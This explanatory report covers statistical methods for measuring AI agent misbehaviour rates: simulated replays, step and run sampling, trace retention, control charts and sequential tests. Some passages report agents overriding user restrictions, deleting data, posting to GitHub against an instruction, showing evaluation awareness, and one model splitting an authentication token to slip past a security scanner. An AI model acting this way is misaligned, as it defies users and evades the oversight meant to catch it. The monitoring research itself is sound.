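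The simulation scored lower than real traffic on the two measures based on reasoning. One explanation, from a reply in the forum discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues, is that models tend to mention tests when something unexpected happens, and fewer unexpected things happen in a simulation without simulated tools. Examples include a tool error and a file that has changed since the model last read it.

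### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a chat requires only the text, but a coding agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests to other systems. Those systems have changed by the time of the replay. Connecting an unreleased model to the live versions could also cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast, such as deleted data or leaked passwords.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls with their responses, and read-only access to some network services. The simulator can return the original result when the agent repeats a command from the original run, and it can execute programs that need only the code in an isolated copy.

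They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared one real and one simulated ending for the same task and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all the additions, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That result depends on the judge. In the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and the simulated ending won only 42% and 42.6% of the time. The tasks and the tested models had also changed, so a better judge may not be the only reason for the lower win rates. Comparing simulated failure rates with real ones is a more direct check. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding traffic, the rates of misaligned behaviour were roughly within the margins of error of the real ones.

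The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would show severe misbehaviour more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI counts an action as severe if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object to it, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' actual use of Sol. In *GPT-5.6*, the outside commentator thezvi described Sol's tendency to override users' restrictions as worrying for practical use, but welcomed OpenAI's openness about it.

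OpenAI gave Astra and Sol the same 54,218 tasks. Its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's runs (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%), a reduction of 53%. If the two counts are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so random variation is unlikely to explain the difference.

Evaluation awareness is harder to rule out. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model had shown such signs, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. But this excludes only tasks where a model wrote down its awareness. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, and the monitor relies on that reasoning, so some of the fall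 in flags could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

The monitor may also undercount new kinds of misbehaviour. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI tested it on 21 real transcripts that people had labelled severe, and it rated them severe 97.6% of the time. When OpenAI removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, the monitor rated fewer than half of severe cases as severe, although it gave 95% of severe cases at least the next rating down.

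The tasks came from OpenAI's employees and included only those whose files the company could reconstruct. OpenAI treats the results as evidence about internal use and warns against reading them as a direct measure of safety for customers.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers don't have access to ChatGPT's traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tried replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of volunteered chats. These conversations took place in 2023 and 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

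Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. When comparing two models, the WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but it is a weak basis for choosing between models.

Some forecasts also had much larger errors than the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. They report that 95% of the forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, or a factor of about 11. With a forecast of 10 per 100,000, the real rate could therefore be as low as 1 or as high as 100 per 100,000.

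Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the conversations predate that model. A replay can therefore reveal a failure that was absent from the original chats. But forecast errors for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents and tools, including calculator hacking, were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

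Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect varied by behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

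Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in artificial conversations. For those models, the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

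Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for this agreement. Ordinary chats may contain a signal about serious misbehaviour, or Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals. They also acknowledge that a judge from OpenAI might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. Someone would need traffic data from all four companies to check whether the ranking matches how often each model misbehaves in use.

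## Sampling steps and tool calls while an agent is working

A chat reply gives a grader one thing to check, but a coding agent may read files, run commands and edit code for an hour before it reports back. Everything an agent does on one task is a run, and each action within it, such as a tool call, is a step. A developer can wait for the run to end and grade the result, or check a sample of the steps, even while the agent is still working. Manufacturers call this in-process sampling when they check products partway through production.

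### The manufacturing rule

A tablet factory mixes powders, presses them into tablets and often coats them. If the powder is badly mixed, some tablets contain too much of the drug and others too little, and a test of a few finished tablets may not reveal it. US drug regulations therefore require manufacturers to test samples during production. *Sampling and testing of in-process materials and drug products* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021) covers properties such as tablet weight and how evenly the powder is mixed, and gives the start or end of a "significant phase" as examples of when to test. A separate rule, *Testing and release for distribution* (eCFR, the code's online edition), also requires laboratory tests of every finished batch before release.

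The regulations don't define "significant phase." The US drug regulator's draft guidance, *Considerations for Complying With 21 CFR 211.110* (FDA, 2025), asks each manufacturer to define its own phases and justify where and when it tests. It recommends sampling at set times for some properties. It also rejects relying only on a computer model of the process, because a model that assumes even mixing can't detect powder clumping on the walls of the mixer.

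For an agent, the significant phases might be the moments before it sends an email, deletes data or publishes code. The FDA's objection to models also applies to agents. A developer could train a classifier to predict from the first 20 steps whether a run will fail, but would still have to grade some real outcomes to find out when the predictions stop being accurate.

A small sample of a well-mixed drug powder describes the whole batch because one spoonful is much like another. The steps of an agent's run are all different, and the only one that matters may be number 140 of 200, so a small sample can miss it. Reading a log doesn't use it up, though, so a developer can sample steps during the run and still read the whole run afterwards.

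### What the steps show and what the result shows

*Annotrace* (2026), which presents a tool for labelling the steps of agent runs, describes a group of agents that correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. A grader who looked only at the answer would count this as a success, but the agents wasted eight rounds of searching, and one reported a verification that its own reasoning contradicted. If such false reports are common, the agents will sometimes give wrong answers and claim to have verified them.

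Reviewing an agent's steps can also reveal harm that the final result doesn't show. For example, an agent might copy a customer's password into a public log and then fix a bug correctly.

Some mistakes can be identified only after the agent has finished. A failed test at step 30 may be a mistake, or the agent may have written a test that it expected to fail until it fixed the code. Error messages are a poor way to tell the difference, and *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that they often don't point to the root cause of a failure. Omissions are even harder to identify early, because a reviewer can't say that an agent forgot to back up the data until it has had its last chance to do so.

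A developer should therefore keep the two kinds of rate separate. *A^2E* (2026), a system for auditing agents, gives separate scores for an agent's reasoning and actions, its final result, and operational measures of the whole run. In a single combined score, a correct answer could hide a bad step.

Step-level grading can also make long runs look worse than short ones even if the agent does equally well on both, because each step is another chance for a false flag. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one clean step in 1,000. If a run counts as bad when any step is flagged, about 1% of clean 10-step runs will count as bad, compared with 18% of clean 200-step runs (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

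### Whole runs, single steps, or steps within runs

| What the developer draws | What it can estimate directly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole runs | Share of runs that fail | Each long run takes a lot of reading |
| Single steps from the whole log | Share of steps that break a rule | Says little about how steps combine |
| Runs, then a few steps in each | Share of steps that break a rule, and how it varies between runs | Misses much of what happens in each run |

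Long runs are common. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes an agent that might make hundreds of calls to process one loan application. It also notes that the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

Drawing runs and then steps is two-stage sampling. If the developer draws n of N runs and then m of the L steps in each, a step's chance of selection is

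π = (n/N) × (m/L)

When a developer checks the same number of steps in every sampled run, each step in a long run is less likely to be checked, so it needs a larger weight. Suppose 90% of runs have 10 steps each, and 0.1% of those steps break a rule. The other 10% of runs have 200 steps each, and 0.5% of those steps break a rule. The rate across all steps is 0.38%. If the developer checks five steps per sampled run and doesn't weight the results, its estimate will average 0.14%, because short runs supply 90% of the sampled steps but only 31% of the steps in the log.

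Checking the same fraction of steps in every run, say one in ten, gives every sampled step the same weight. But most of the sample then comes from a few long runs, and steps from the same run tend to resemble each other, which raises the design effect.

### Length bias

The opposite mistake is to choose runs by drawing steps. A developer may do this without meaning to, by picking random lines from a log of tool calls and then opening the run each line belongs to. A 200-step run has 20 times as many lines as a 10-step run, so it is 20 times as likely to be picked.

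Suppose the short runs fail 1% of the time and the long ones 20%. The failure rate per run is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

The average run has 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29 steps, of which 20 come from long runs. Choosing runs through random steps therefore gives a long run 20/29, or 69%, of the time, and the apparent failure rate is

(9/29) × 1% + (20/29) × 20% = 14.1%

That is nearly five times the true rate, and sampling more steps won't correct it. The bias depends on how strongly run length is associated with failure. Sampling steps this way gives a rate of p + Cov(L, y)/L̄, where p is the true rate, L is a run's length, L̄ is the average length, and y is 1 for a run that fails and 0 otherwise. If long and short runs fail equally often, the covariance and the bias are both zero.

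The correction is to weight each draw by one over the run's length, as in other weighted estimators:

p̂ = Σ(y/L) / Σ(1/L)

In 1,000 draws, about 310 will be short runs, three of them failures, and 690 will be long runs, 138 of them failures. The weighted failures come to 3.1/10 + 138/200 = 1.0 and the total weight is 310/10 + 690/200 = 34.5, which gives a failure rate of 2.9%.

L must be the run's final length, so a developer who draws a step from an unfinished run can't calculate the step's weight until the run ends. L must also count only what was in the sampling frame, so if the log contains only tool calls, L excludes the messages between them.

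With the correction, 1,000 draws give an estimate nearly as precise as 1,000 runs chosen at random (the variance is about 5% higher). But the draws take far more work to grade, because they contain about 141,000 steps, compared with 29,000 in the random runs. If the log has run IDs, the developer should draw from a list of them. When grading time is proportional to length, Neyman allocation adjusted for grading time would assign 91% of the sample to short runs and 9% to long ones, which is almost exactly the split a random draw of runs gives.

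A random sample of steps also over-represents systems with longer runs. In *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of how coding agents go wrong, runs averaged 41.2 steps with the agent software SWE-Agent and 19.9 with MiniSWE-Agent. If both had the same number of runs, about two-thirds of the sampled steps would come from SWE-Agent. That alone would barely change a combined success rate, because SWE-Agent succeeded 37.5% of the time and MiniSWE-Agent 32.8%, but it would change a combined count of the tools that agents use.

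Sampling agents at random moments creates the same bias, but by duration instead of number of steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long each turn of its coding agent, Claude Code, lasts before the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 one turn in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes. A 45-minute turn is 60 times as likely to be under way at a random moment as a 45-second one.

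### Anthropic's sample of a million tool calls

A developer may have to sample steps even when it would prefer to sample whole runs. In the same study, Anthropic could not reliably tell which requests belonged to the same run, because its customers build their own agents on its API. It therefore drew 998,481 tool calls at random and had Claude classify each one, using the preceding instructions and conversation as context.

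Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, but not necessarily half of the agent tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample over-represents deployments that make many calls in sequence. If coding runs took five times as many calls as other runs on average, only about one run in six would be a coding run. The developer would need run lengths to correct for this, and the API data doesn't include them.

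Claude judged 0.8% of the calls to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. A sample of separate calls gives only a wide range for the share of runs with an irreversible action. If every run had 50 calls, that share could be anywhere from 0.8%, if the irreversible calls filled whole runs, to 40%, if each was in a different run.

The figures for human involvement have a similar problem. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, but the share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Complex tasks presumably take more calls, so the average over tasks would be higher than 73%. Claude also sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, which inflates the figure.

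Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but almost all of that use is programming. A later Anthropic study analyzed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Because the study counted sessions, a long one no longer counted more than a short one, but the results don't cover customers' own agents.

A developer that can recognise irreversible calls from the tool's name can oversample them, just as it would oversample outputs flagged by a classifier. If it can grade 10,000 out of a million calls, it could grade all of the roughly 8,000 irreversible ones and one in 500 of the rest. A simple random sample of the same size would contain only about 80 irreversible calls.

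### What sparse checks miss

Suppose a developer checks each step with a 10% chance, independently of the others, and the grader recognises a violation whenever it checks a step that shows one. A violation visible in k steps is then caught with probability

1 − 0.9ᵏ

| Steps in which the violation is visible | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 22 | 90% |

Spacing out the checks helps with violations that last several steps. If the developer checks every tenth step from a random starting point, it has a 50% chance of catching a violation that lasts five consecutive steps and always catches one that lasts ten. The chance of catching a one-step violation stays at 10%.

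Even if checking one in ten steps misses most violations, the developer can still estimate how many steps break a rule by multiplying the number found by ten. Estimating the share of runs with a violation is harder because it depends on how many steps each violation is visible in. Suppose the checks find a violation in 2% of runs. The true share is 20% if each violation is visible in only one step, but about 5% if each is visible in five.

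To find out which, the developer can read the flagged runs in full and count the visible steps in each. Suppose it flags 101 runs, of which 60 have one bad step and 41 have five. Dividing each count by the chance that such a run is flagged gives 60/0.10 = 600 runs and 41/0.41 = 100 runs, so about 700 runs contain a violation. One-step violations make up 59% of the flagged runs but an estimated 86% of all runs with a violation, so a developer that studied only the flagged runs would underestimate their share.

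### Violations made of harmless steps

Sometimes an agent breaks a rule through a combination of steps that are each allowed. For example, it may be allowed to read a confidential file and to upload files to an outside server, but uploading that confidential file is a leak. If a developer samples each step independently with a 10% probability, it has a 1% chance of sampling both steps, and a 0.1% chance of sampling all the steps of a three-step violation. Even if it samples every step of the violation, a grader who sees them separately, mixed in with thousands of others, won't connect them.

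*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case from OpenAI's internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. While solving a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions, and it tried to get them from the system that scored the answers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them only when the program ran, so that the scanner would not find the full token in one place.

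The model explained in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was trying to get past the scanner. A grader who read one of these explanations could have recognised the problem from a single step, but one who saw only the commands would have needed several in sequence.

In another case from the same post, the user had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model also submitted them to a public project on GitHub, as called for in the project's own rules. Submitting code to GitHub is normal for a coding agent, so the step looks wrong only to someone who has read the user's instruction.

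Giving the grader everything that came before the sampled step, as Anthropic did with its tool calls, solves the GitHub case and part of the file-leak problem. A grader who can see that the agent read the file earlier needs to sample only the upload to recognise the leak, so checking 10% of steps raises the chance of catching it from 1% to 10%. A grader who samples the step where the agent reads the file still has no reason to flag it. To estimate how many runs contain such a sequence, the developer should sample whole runs.

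OpenAI responded by having an automated monitor review the whole run as it develops. To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and that those they missed were all low in severity. This is encouraging, but the post gives no counts. Because OpenAI chose situations in which the model had already misbehaved, the test measures how well the monitor recognises known problems, not how often problems occur. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, which makes a before-and-after comparison less exact.

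OpenAI also says it has seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. Without the number of runs in that period, nobody can use the rule of three to put an upper bound on the rate of such attempts. Any such rate would also describe the model together with its monitor, because the monitor can pause runs that might otherwise have ended in a serious violation.

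### Choosing what to record at the start or at the end

A developer can only sample what it has recorded, and recording every detail of every run can be expensive. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and developers increasingly use it for agents. In OpenTelemetry, a trace is the record of one request, which for an agent would usually be a run, and a span is one operation within it. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes two times when a program can decide which traces to keep.

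Head sampling decides whether to keep a trace as early as possible. Usually the program uses the trace's ID to select a fixed percentage of traces, such as 5%, and keeps every span of those it selects. This is simple and gives every run the same known chance of being kept. Making one decision for the whole run is important for agents, because if the program kept each step independently with a 10% chance, it would record a complete 10-step run only once in 10 billion runs. Sub-agents also need to carry the ID of the run that started them, or the developer will lose the record of part of the work.

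With tail sampling, the program decides whether to keep a run after all or most of its spans are complete. It can then keep every run with an error, every unusually slow run, or a larger share of runs from a new product. However, it has to store every run until it decides, which can take dozens or even hundreds of computers, according to OpenTelemetry.

The stored runs then include too many with errors, so the developer has to weight them like any other sample that favours suspicious outputs. If it keeps every run with an error message and 1% of the others, each stored run without one counts 100 times.

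Weights can't correct for a rule that keeps only runs with errors, because the other runs have no chance of selection. The HotpotQA run with the contradicted verification ended in a correct answer, so this rule would have excluded it if it produced no error message.

The sampling rate can also change without anyone noticing. OpenTelemetry warns that an overloaded tail sampler may have to fall back on a simpler method. If the program doesn't store each run's chance of selection, the developer will use the wrong weights for the busiest hours.

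Tail sampling also works poorly for agents that run for hours or days. If the sampling program stops waiting after ten minutes, it decides whether to keep a long run before seeing how it ends. Grading only the runs that have finished by a set date also leaves out many of the long ones. In the length-bias example, if none of the 200-step runs had finished yet, the failure rate would appear to be 1% instead of 2.9%. It is better to choose runs by when they started, wait for them to end, and count those that never do as a separate outcome.

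Filters that make sense for research can have the same effect. *CodeTracer* began with 7,936 runs and removed 1,425 that had timed out. Later it removed 1,958 correct runs with fewer than ten steps, because they revealed little about failures. The final 3,326 runs are useful for studying what goes wrong, but the share of failures among them is not the agents' failure rate.

A program can also combine the two methods. For example, it could select 10% of runs at the start and, when they end, keep all of those with errors and a fifth of the others. The runs with errors then have a weight of 10, and the others have a weight of 50. Selecting runs at the start lets the program save extra detail that may no longer exist by the end, such as the contents of a file before the agent changed it.

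### When to check every run

OpenTelemetry advises against sampling when a system produces only tens of small traces per second or fewer. But even ten traces per second add up to 864,000 a day, far more than people could grade. A developer that can afford the storage should therefore keep all its runs and sample only for grading.

Ordinary code can check every step for some violations, such as deleting a file outside the agent's own folder, at almost no cost, so sampling has no advantage for these checks. Checks that need a language model cost more, especially if the model grades each step separately. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* proposes a single model call per run to limit cost and delay, and intends this to supplement human review rather than replace it.

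Checking every run is most worthwhile when failures are rare and serious. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 triggered an alert of moderate severity, and no real run reached the highest level. If there were 20 million runs, that is one alert in 20,000, and a random sample of 10,000 would probably have contained none. Many of the alerts came from employees who were deliberately trying to provoke the model, so this rate doesn't show how often it misbehaves in normal use.

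When a developer grades every run, the rate for that period has no sampling error, but it still includes the grader's mistakes. OpenAI's monitor flagged every case that employees had reported through other channels, which is a useful test of how well it catches problems that people notice. To estimate how many problems both the employees and the monitor missed, people would have to read a random sample of the runs that raised no alert.

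## Repeated samples of live traffic

A failure rate measured in March could be wrong by May because the developer has edited the model's instructions, a news event has changed what people ask about, or another company has updated a tool the model uses. To detect a change in the rate, the developer has to draw a new sample at regular intervals and decide each time whether the rate has moved by more than chance would explain.

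### A control chart for daily samples

A control chart plots the failure rate of each sample over time, with a line at the usual rate and a limit on either side. A sample outside the limits raises an alarm. In *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)*, a manual for the statistics software SAS, the default limits are three standard errors from the baseline p₀:

limits = p₀ ± 3 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

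Suppose a developer grades 2,000 random outputs a day and the baseline failure rate is 1%. The standard error is 0.22 percentage points, so the limits are 0.33% and 1.67%. An alarm is raised by 34 or more failures in a day, or by six or fewer. A very low count is worth checking because the grader may have stopped working.

If nothing changes, this chart gives about one false alarm a year. If the rate rises to 1.5%, the average day has 30 failures. The count then reaches 34 on roughly a quarter of days, so the developer will wait about four days, on average, for an alarm.

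A limit of three standard errors works poorly for rare failures. With a baseline of 0.01%, the same sample contains a failure about once in five days, and the upper limit is 1.5 failures. Two failures in one day would then raise an alarm, and that happens by chance about every 57 days. A limit chosen from exact probabilities, which the SAS manual also allows, is better. Requiring three failures would cut false alarms to fewer than one every two years.

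The baseline is itself an estimate, usually from an initial run of samples, as NCSS's software manual *P Charts* describes. Suppose 25 days of samples give a baseline of 0.95% when the true rate is 1%, which is quite likely. The upper limit is then slightly too low, and false alarms above it come about every 220 days instead of every 390.

### Daily and weekly cycles

These limits are correct only if the true rate stays constant from day to day, which it rarely does. Suppose it varies around 1% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, because people ask for different things on different days. False alarms then occur about once every 39 days. If the developer grades 20,000 outputs a day instead of 2,000, the limits tighten but the real variation stays the same, so alarms occur on nearly a third of days. The developer should set the limits from the scatter of past measured daily rates, which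 includes both sampling error and real variation.

Some of the variation is predictable. A failure rate of 0.9% on weekdays and 1.25% at weekends averages 1% over the week, but about one weekend day in 20 will cross the upper limit even when nothing is wrong. The developer can compare each Saturday with earlier Saturdays, or compare whole weeks.

Each day's sample should be spread over all 24 hours and weighted by each hour's traffic. If customers' automated jobs start on the hour, for example, a program that samples on the hour will pick up far too many of them.

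### Cumulative sums for small, lasting changes

A control chart judges each day alone, so it is slow to notice a small rise that lasts. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. For each day, the developer calculates z, the number of standard errors by which the result exceeds the baseline, and updates a running total:

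Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ − k)

Subtracting k stops ordinary days from building up the total, and the floor at zero stops a run of good days from hiding a later problem. The chart raises an alarm when S passes a limit, h. A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5. According to lecture slides titled *Statistical Process Control* (2026), setting k to half the change the developer wants to detect gives the shortest average delay of any chart with the same rate of false alarms.

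In the example, a normal day has 20 failures with a standard error of 4.45.

| Day | Failures | z | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | 1.57 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.90 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 25 | 1.12 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 28 | 1.80 | 3.39 |
| 6 | 23 | 0.67 | 3.57 |
| 7 | 26 | 1.35 | 4.42 |
| 8 | 29 | 2.02 | 5.94 |

No day comes near 34 failures, so the control chart doesn't raise an alarm, but the CUSUM chart does on day 8. The CUSUM total was last zero on day 1, which suggests that the change began around then. The seven days since then average 26 failures, or 1.3%. This is probably a little higher than the true failure rate, because an unlucky run of days helps to trigger the alarm.

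The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average wait for an alarm on charts that detect both rises and falls. The rates in the second column come from applying its figures to the example.

| Rise, in standard errors | New failure rate | Control chart (days) | CUSUM (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 1% | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 1.11% | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 1.22% | 44 | 10 |
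| 2 | 1.44% | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1.67% | 2.0 | 2.6 |

These waits are calculated for a normal distribution with constant spread. Failure counts vary more as the failure rate rises, so the actual waits should be somewhat shorter for both charts. The control chart detects a sudden large rise sooner, so many users run both charts and accept a few more false alarms.

After fixing a problem, the developer can start the total at h/2 instead of zero, in case the fix didn't work. This cuts the average time to detect a one-standard-error rise from 10.4 days to 6.4, but false alarms come every 430 days instead of every 465.

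### Testing again every day

It is tempting to skip the charts and simply test each day whether the rate differs from the baseline at the usual 5% level. But if nothing has changed, 30 independent daily tests will raise at least one false alarm with probability

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

A developer who tests the accumulated sample each day is less likely to get a false alarm than one who tests each day's outputs alone, because successive tests share most of their data. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 daily tests is still over a quarter, and it approaches certainty if the testing continues indefinitely.

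Tracking many behaviours produces more false alarms. Twenty control charts that each give a false alarm every 370 days will together give one about every 18 days. A developer that knows the number of tests in advance can divide the 5% false-alarm probability among them, but a deployed system has no planned end date, so the number of tests is unknown.

### Sequential tests

A sequential test lets the developer check as often as it likes and stop at any time. One way to build it is as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the developer starts with an imaginary account of 1 and bets that the failure rate has risen from 1% to 1.5%. Each failure multiplies the account by 1.5/1, and each clean output multiplies it by 98.5/99, or about 0.995. If the rate is still 1%, the average multiplier is

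0.01 × 1.5 + 0.99 × (0.985/0.99) = 1

The bets are therefore fair, so the account has no tendency to grow. The alarm is triggered if the account reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20, however long the developer continues.

A day with 30 failures in 2,000 outputs multiplies the account by 8.9, so two such days take it to about 80. A normal day with 20 failures multiplies it by 0.15. If the failure rate has risen to 1.5%, the alarm goes off after just under 3,000 outputs on average. A one-sided test planned in advance would need about 2,800 outputs for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, so being able to stop at any time requires few extra outputs here.

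The test needs few samples because the developer guessed the size of the rise correctly. If the true rate is 1.2%, the account usually shrinks and the developer may never get an alarm. A long quiet period also delays the alarm. After 30 normal days, the account is so small that it would take about four weeks to reach 20 if the rate rose to 1.5%. A CUSUM chart avoids this delay by never letting the total fall below zero, but it occasionally raises a false alarm. The betting test therefore works best when the developer starts it at a known moment, such as the release of a new version.

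*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses betting to compare two versions of a model. Both versions answer the same prompts, and another program scores each answer on a trait such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier answers how to bet on the difference between the scores. The auditor can also set a tolerance so that tiny changes don't raise an alarm.

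The researchers removed the safety training from three open models, saving ten altered copies of each. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered copies nearly 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. When the model had not changed, fewer than 5% of tests gave a false alarm. With 24 repetitions per model, that is at most one false alarm each, so the test's mathematical guarantee is better evidence of a low false alarm rate than the experiment. The test can detect when a supplier changes its model without notice, but because its prompts are fixed, it can't detect changes in what users ask for.

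### Confidence sequences and their cost

An alarm doesn't tell the developer what the new rate is. A confidence sequence does, by giving an interval at every look, with a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true rate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a simple way to build one, which is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible looks. With one look a day, day k gets

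6 × 5% / (π²k²)

The error level is 3.04% on day 1, 0.76% on day 2 and 0.0034% on day 30, and the daily levels never add up to more than 5%, however long the developer continues. Each day, the developer pools all the outputs so far and calculates an interval at that day's error level. The table shows the margins, in percentage points, when 1% of outputs fail.

| Day | Outputs so far | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence |
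|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | ±0.44 | ±0.48 |
| 7 | 14,000 | ±0.16 | ±0.29 |
| 30 | 60,000 | ±0.08 | ±0.17 |
| 90 | 180,000 | ±0.05 | ±0.11 |

The sequence takes until day 32 to become as narrow as the ordinary interval on day 7. Suppose a new version fails 1.2% of the time, and the developer wants to stop once the interval excludes 1%. It has about an even chance of stopping by day 25, whereas a single test planned for day 11 would detect the rise 80% of the time. A developer that can commit to one date should do so. (These margins use the normal curve. With few failures, the Clopper-Pearson interval keeps the guarantee.)

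The choice of formula matters a lot for rare failures. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses a bound that assumes the largest possible variance, that of a 50% rate, and stays valid when results are checked after every output. After 60,000 outputs, its margin is about 1.5 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful for a 1% rate. The formula in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 0.74 points, but it doesn't deliver the guarantee it claims. It allows some chance of error for each doubling of the sample, and these chances shrink too slowly to have a finite total. As a result, a true rate near 50% will eventually fall outside the interval.

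Confidence sequences can still save work when differences are large. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) used them to rank language models while results were still coming in. Checking the rankings repeatedly in this way made the ordinary fixed-sample rankings unreliable. The sequences identified the top three models using 6.2% of a full run of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. At a planned look halfway through, they did at least as well as fixed-sample methods on five of six benchmarks, but at an early planned look the fixed-sample methods could certify more about the ranking.

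All of this assumes a constant failure rate. If the system fails 1% of the time for 60 days and 1.5% for the next ten, the average over all 70 days is only 1.07%. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) constructs a confidence sequence that remains valid when the rate drifts, but it covers the running average, so it is a poor guide to last week's rate.

### Pinterest's weekly alert

Pinterest smooths its daily estimates of policy-violating content with a seven-day average and alerts a member of staff when the weekly figure moves by more than a set amount. Dobi and colleagues derive that amount from the daily margin of error. If σ is the standard error of one day's estimate, the half-width of the daily 95% interval is h = 1.96σ. Averaging seven independent days divides the variance by seven, and subtracting one week's average from another's doubles it. For a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of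 detection, the minimum detectable change is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/7) × σ = (2.80/1.96) × √(2/7) × h ≈ 0.76h

In the example with 2,000 outputs a day, h is 0.44 percentage points, so comparing two weekly averages can reveal a rise from 1% to about 1.33%. For three of Pinterest's policy areas, typical figures are 5% to 6.5% of the usual rate.

If the alert threshold is set at the minimum detectable change, a real change of exactly that size will trigger an alert only half the time. A change must be about 1.3 times as large to have an 80% chance of triggering one. The advantage of this stricter threshold is that comparing two weeks with no real change gives a false alert only about 0.5% of the time.

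Dobi and colleagues call the formula a best case, because errors on neighbouring days are often alike. If ρ_ℓ is the correlation between estimates ℓ days apart, the variance of the weekly average grows by the factor

1 + 2 × Σ (1 − ℓ/7)ρ_ℓ, for ℓ from 1 to 6

If the correlation is 0.5 for neighbouring days and halves with each additional day of separation, the variance is 2.4 times as large. The minimum detectable change between adjacent weeks then rises from 0.76h to about 1.1h, even after allowing for the correlation between the two weeks. Pinterest therefore checks its thresholds against past fluctuations. A developer can do the same with a few months of stored estimates.

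### Variation within one OpenAI release

OpenAI's data show that failure rates can change considerably while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly rates of misbehaviour varied within each ChatGPT release and between adjacent releases, dividing the larger rate by the smaller. For the median behaviour, rates varied more within a release than between releases. Above the 75th percentile, they varied more between releases, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model.

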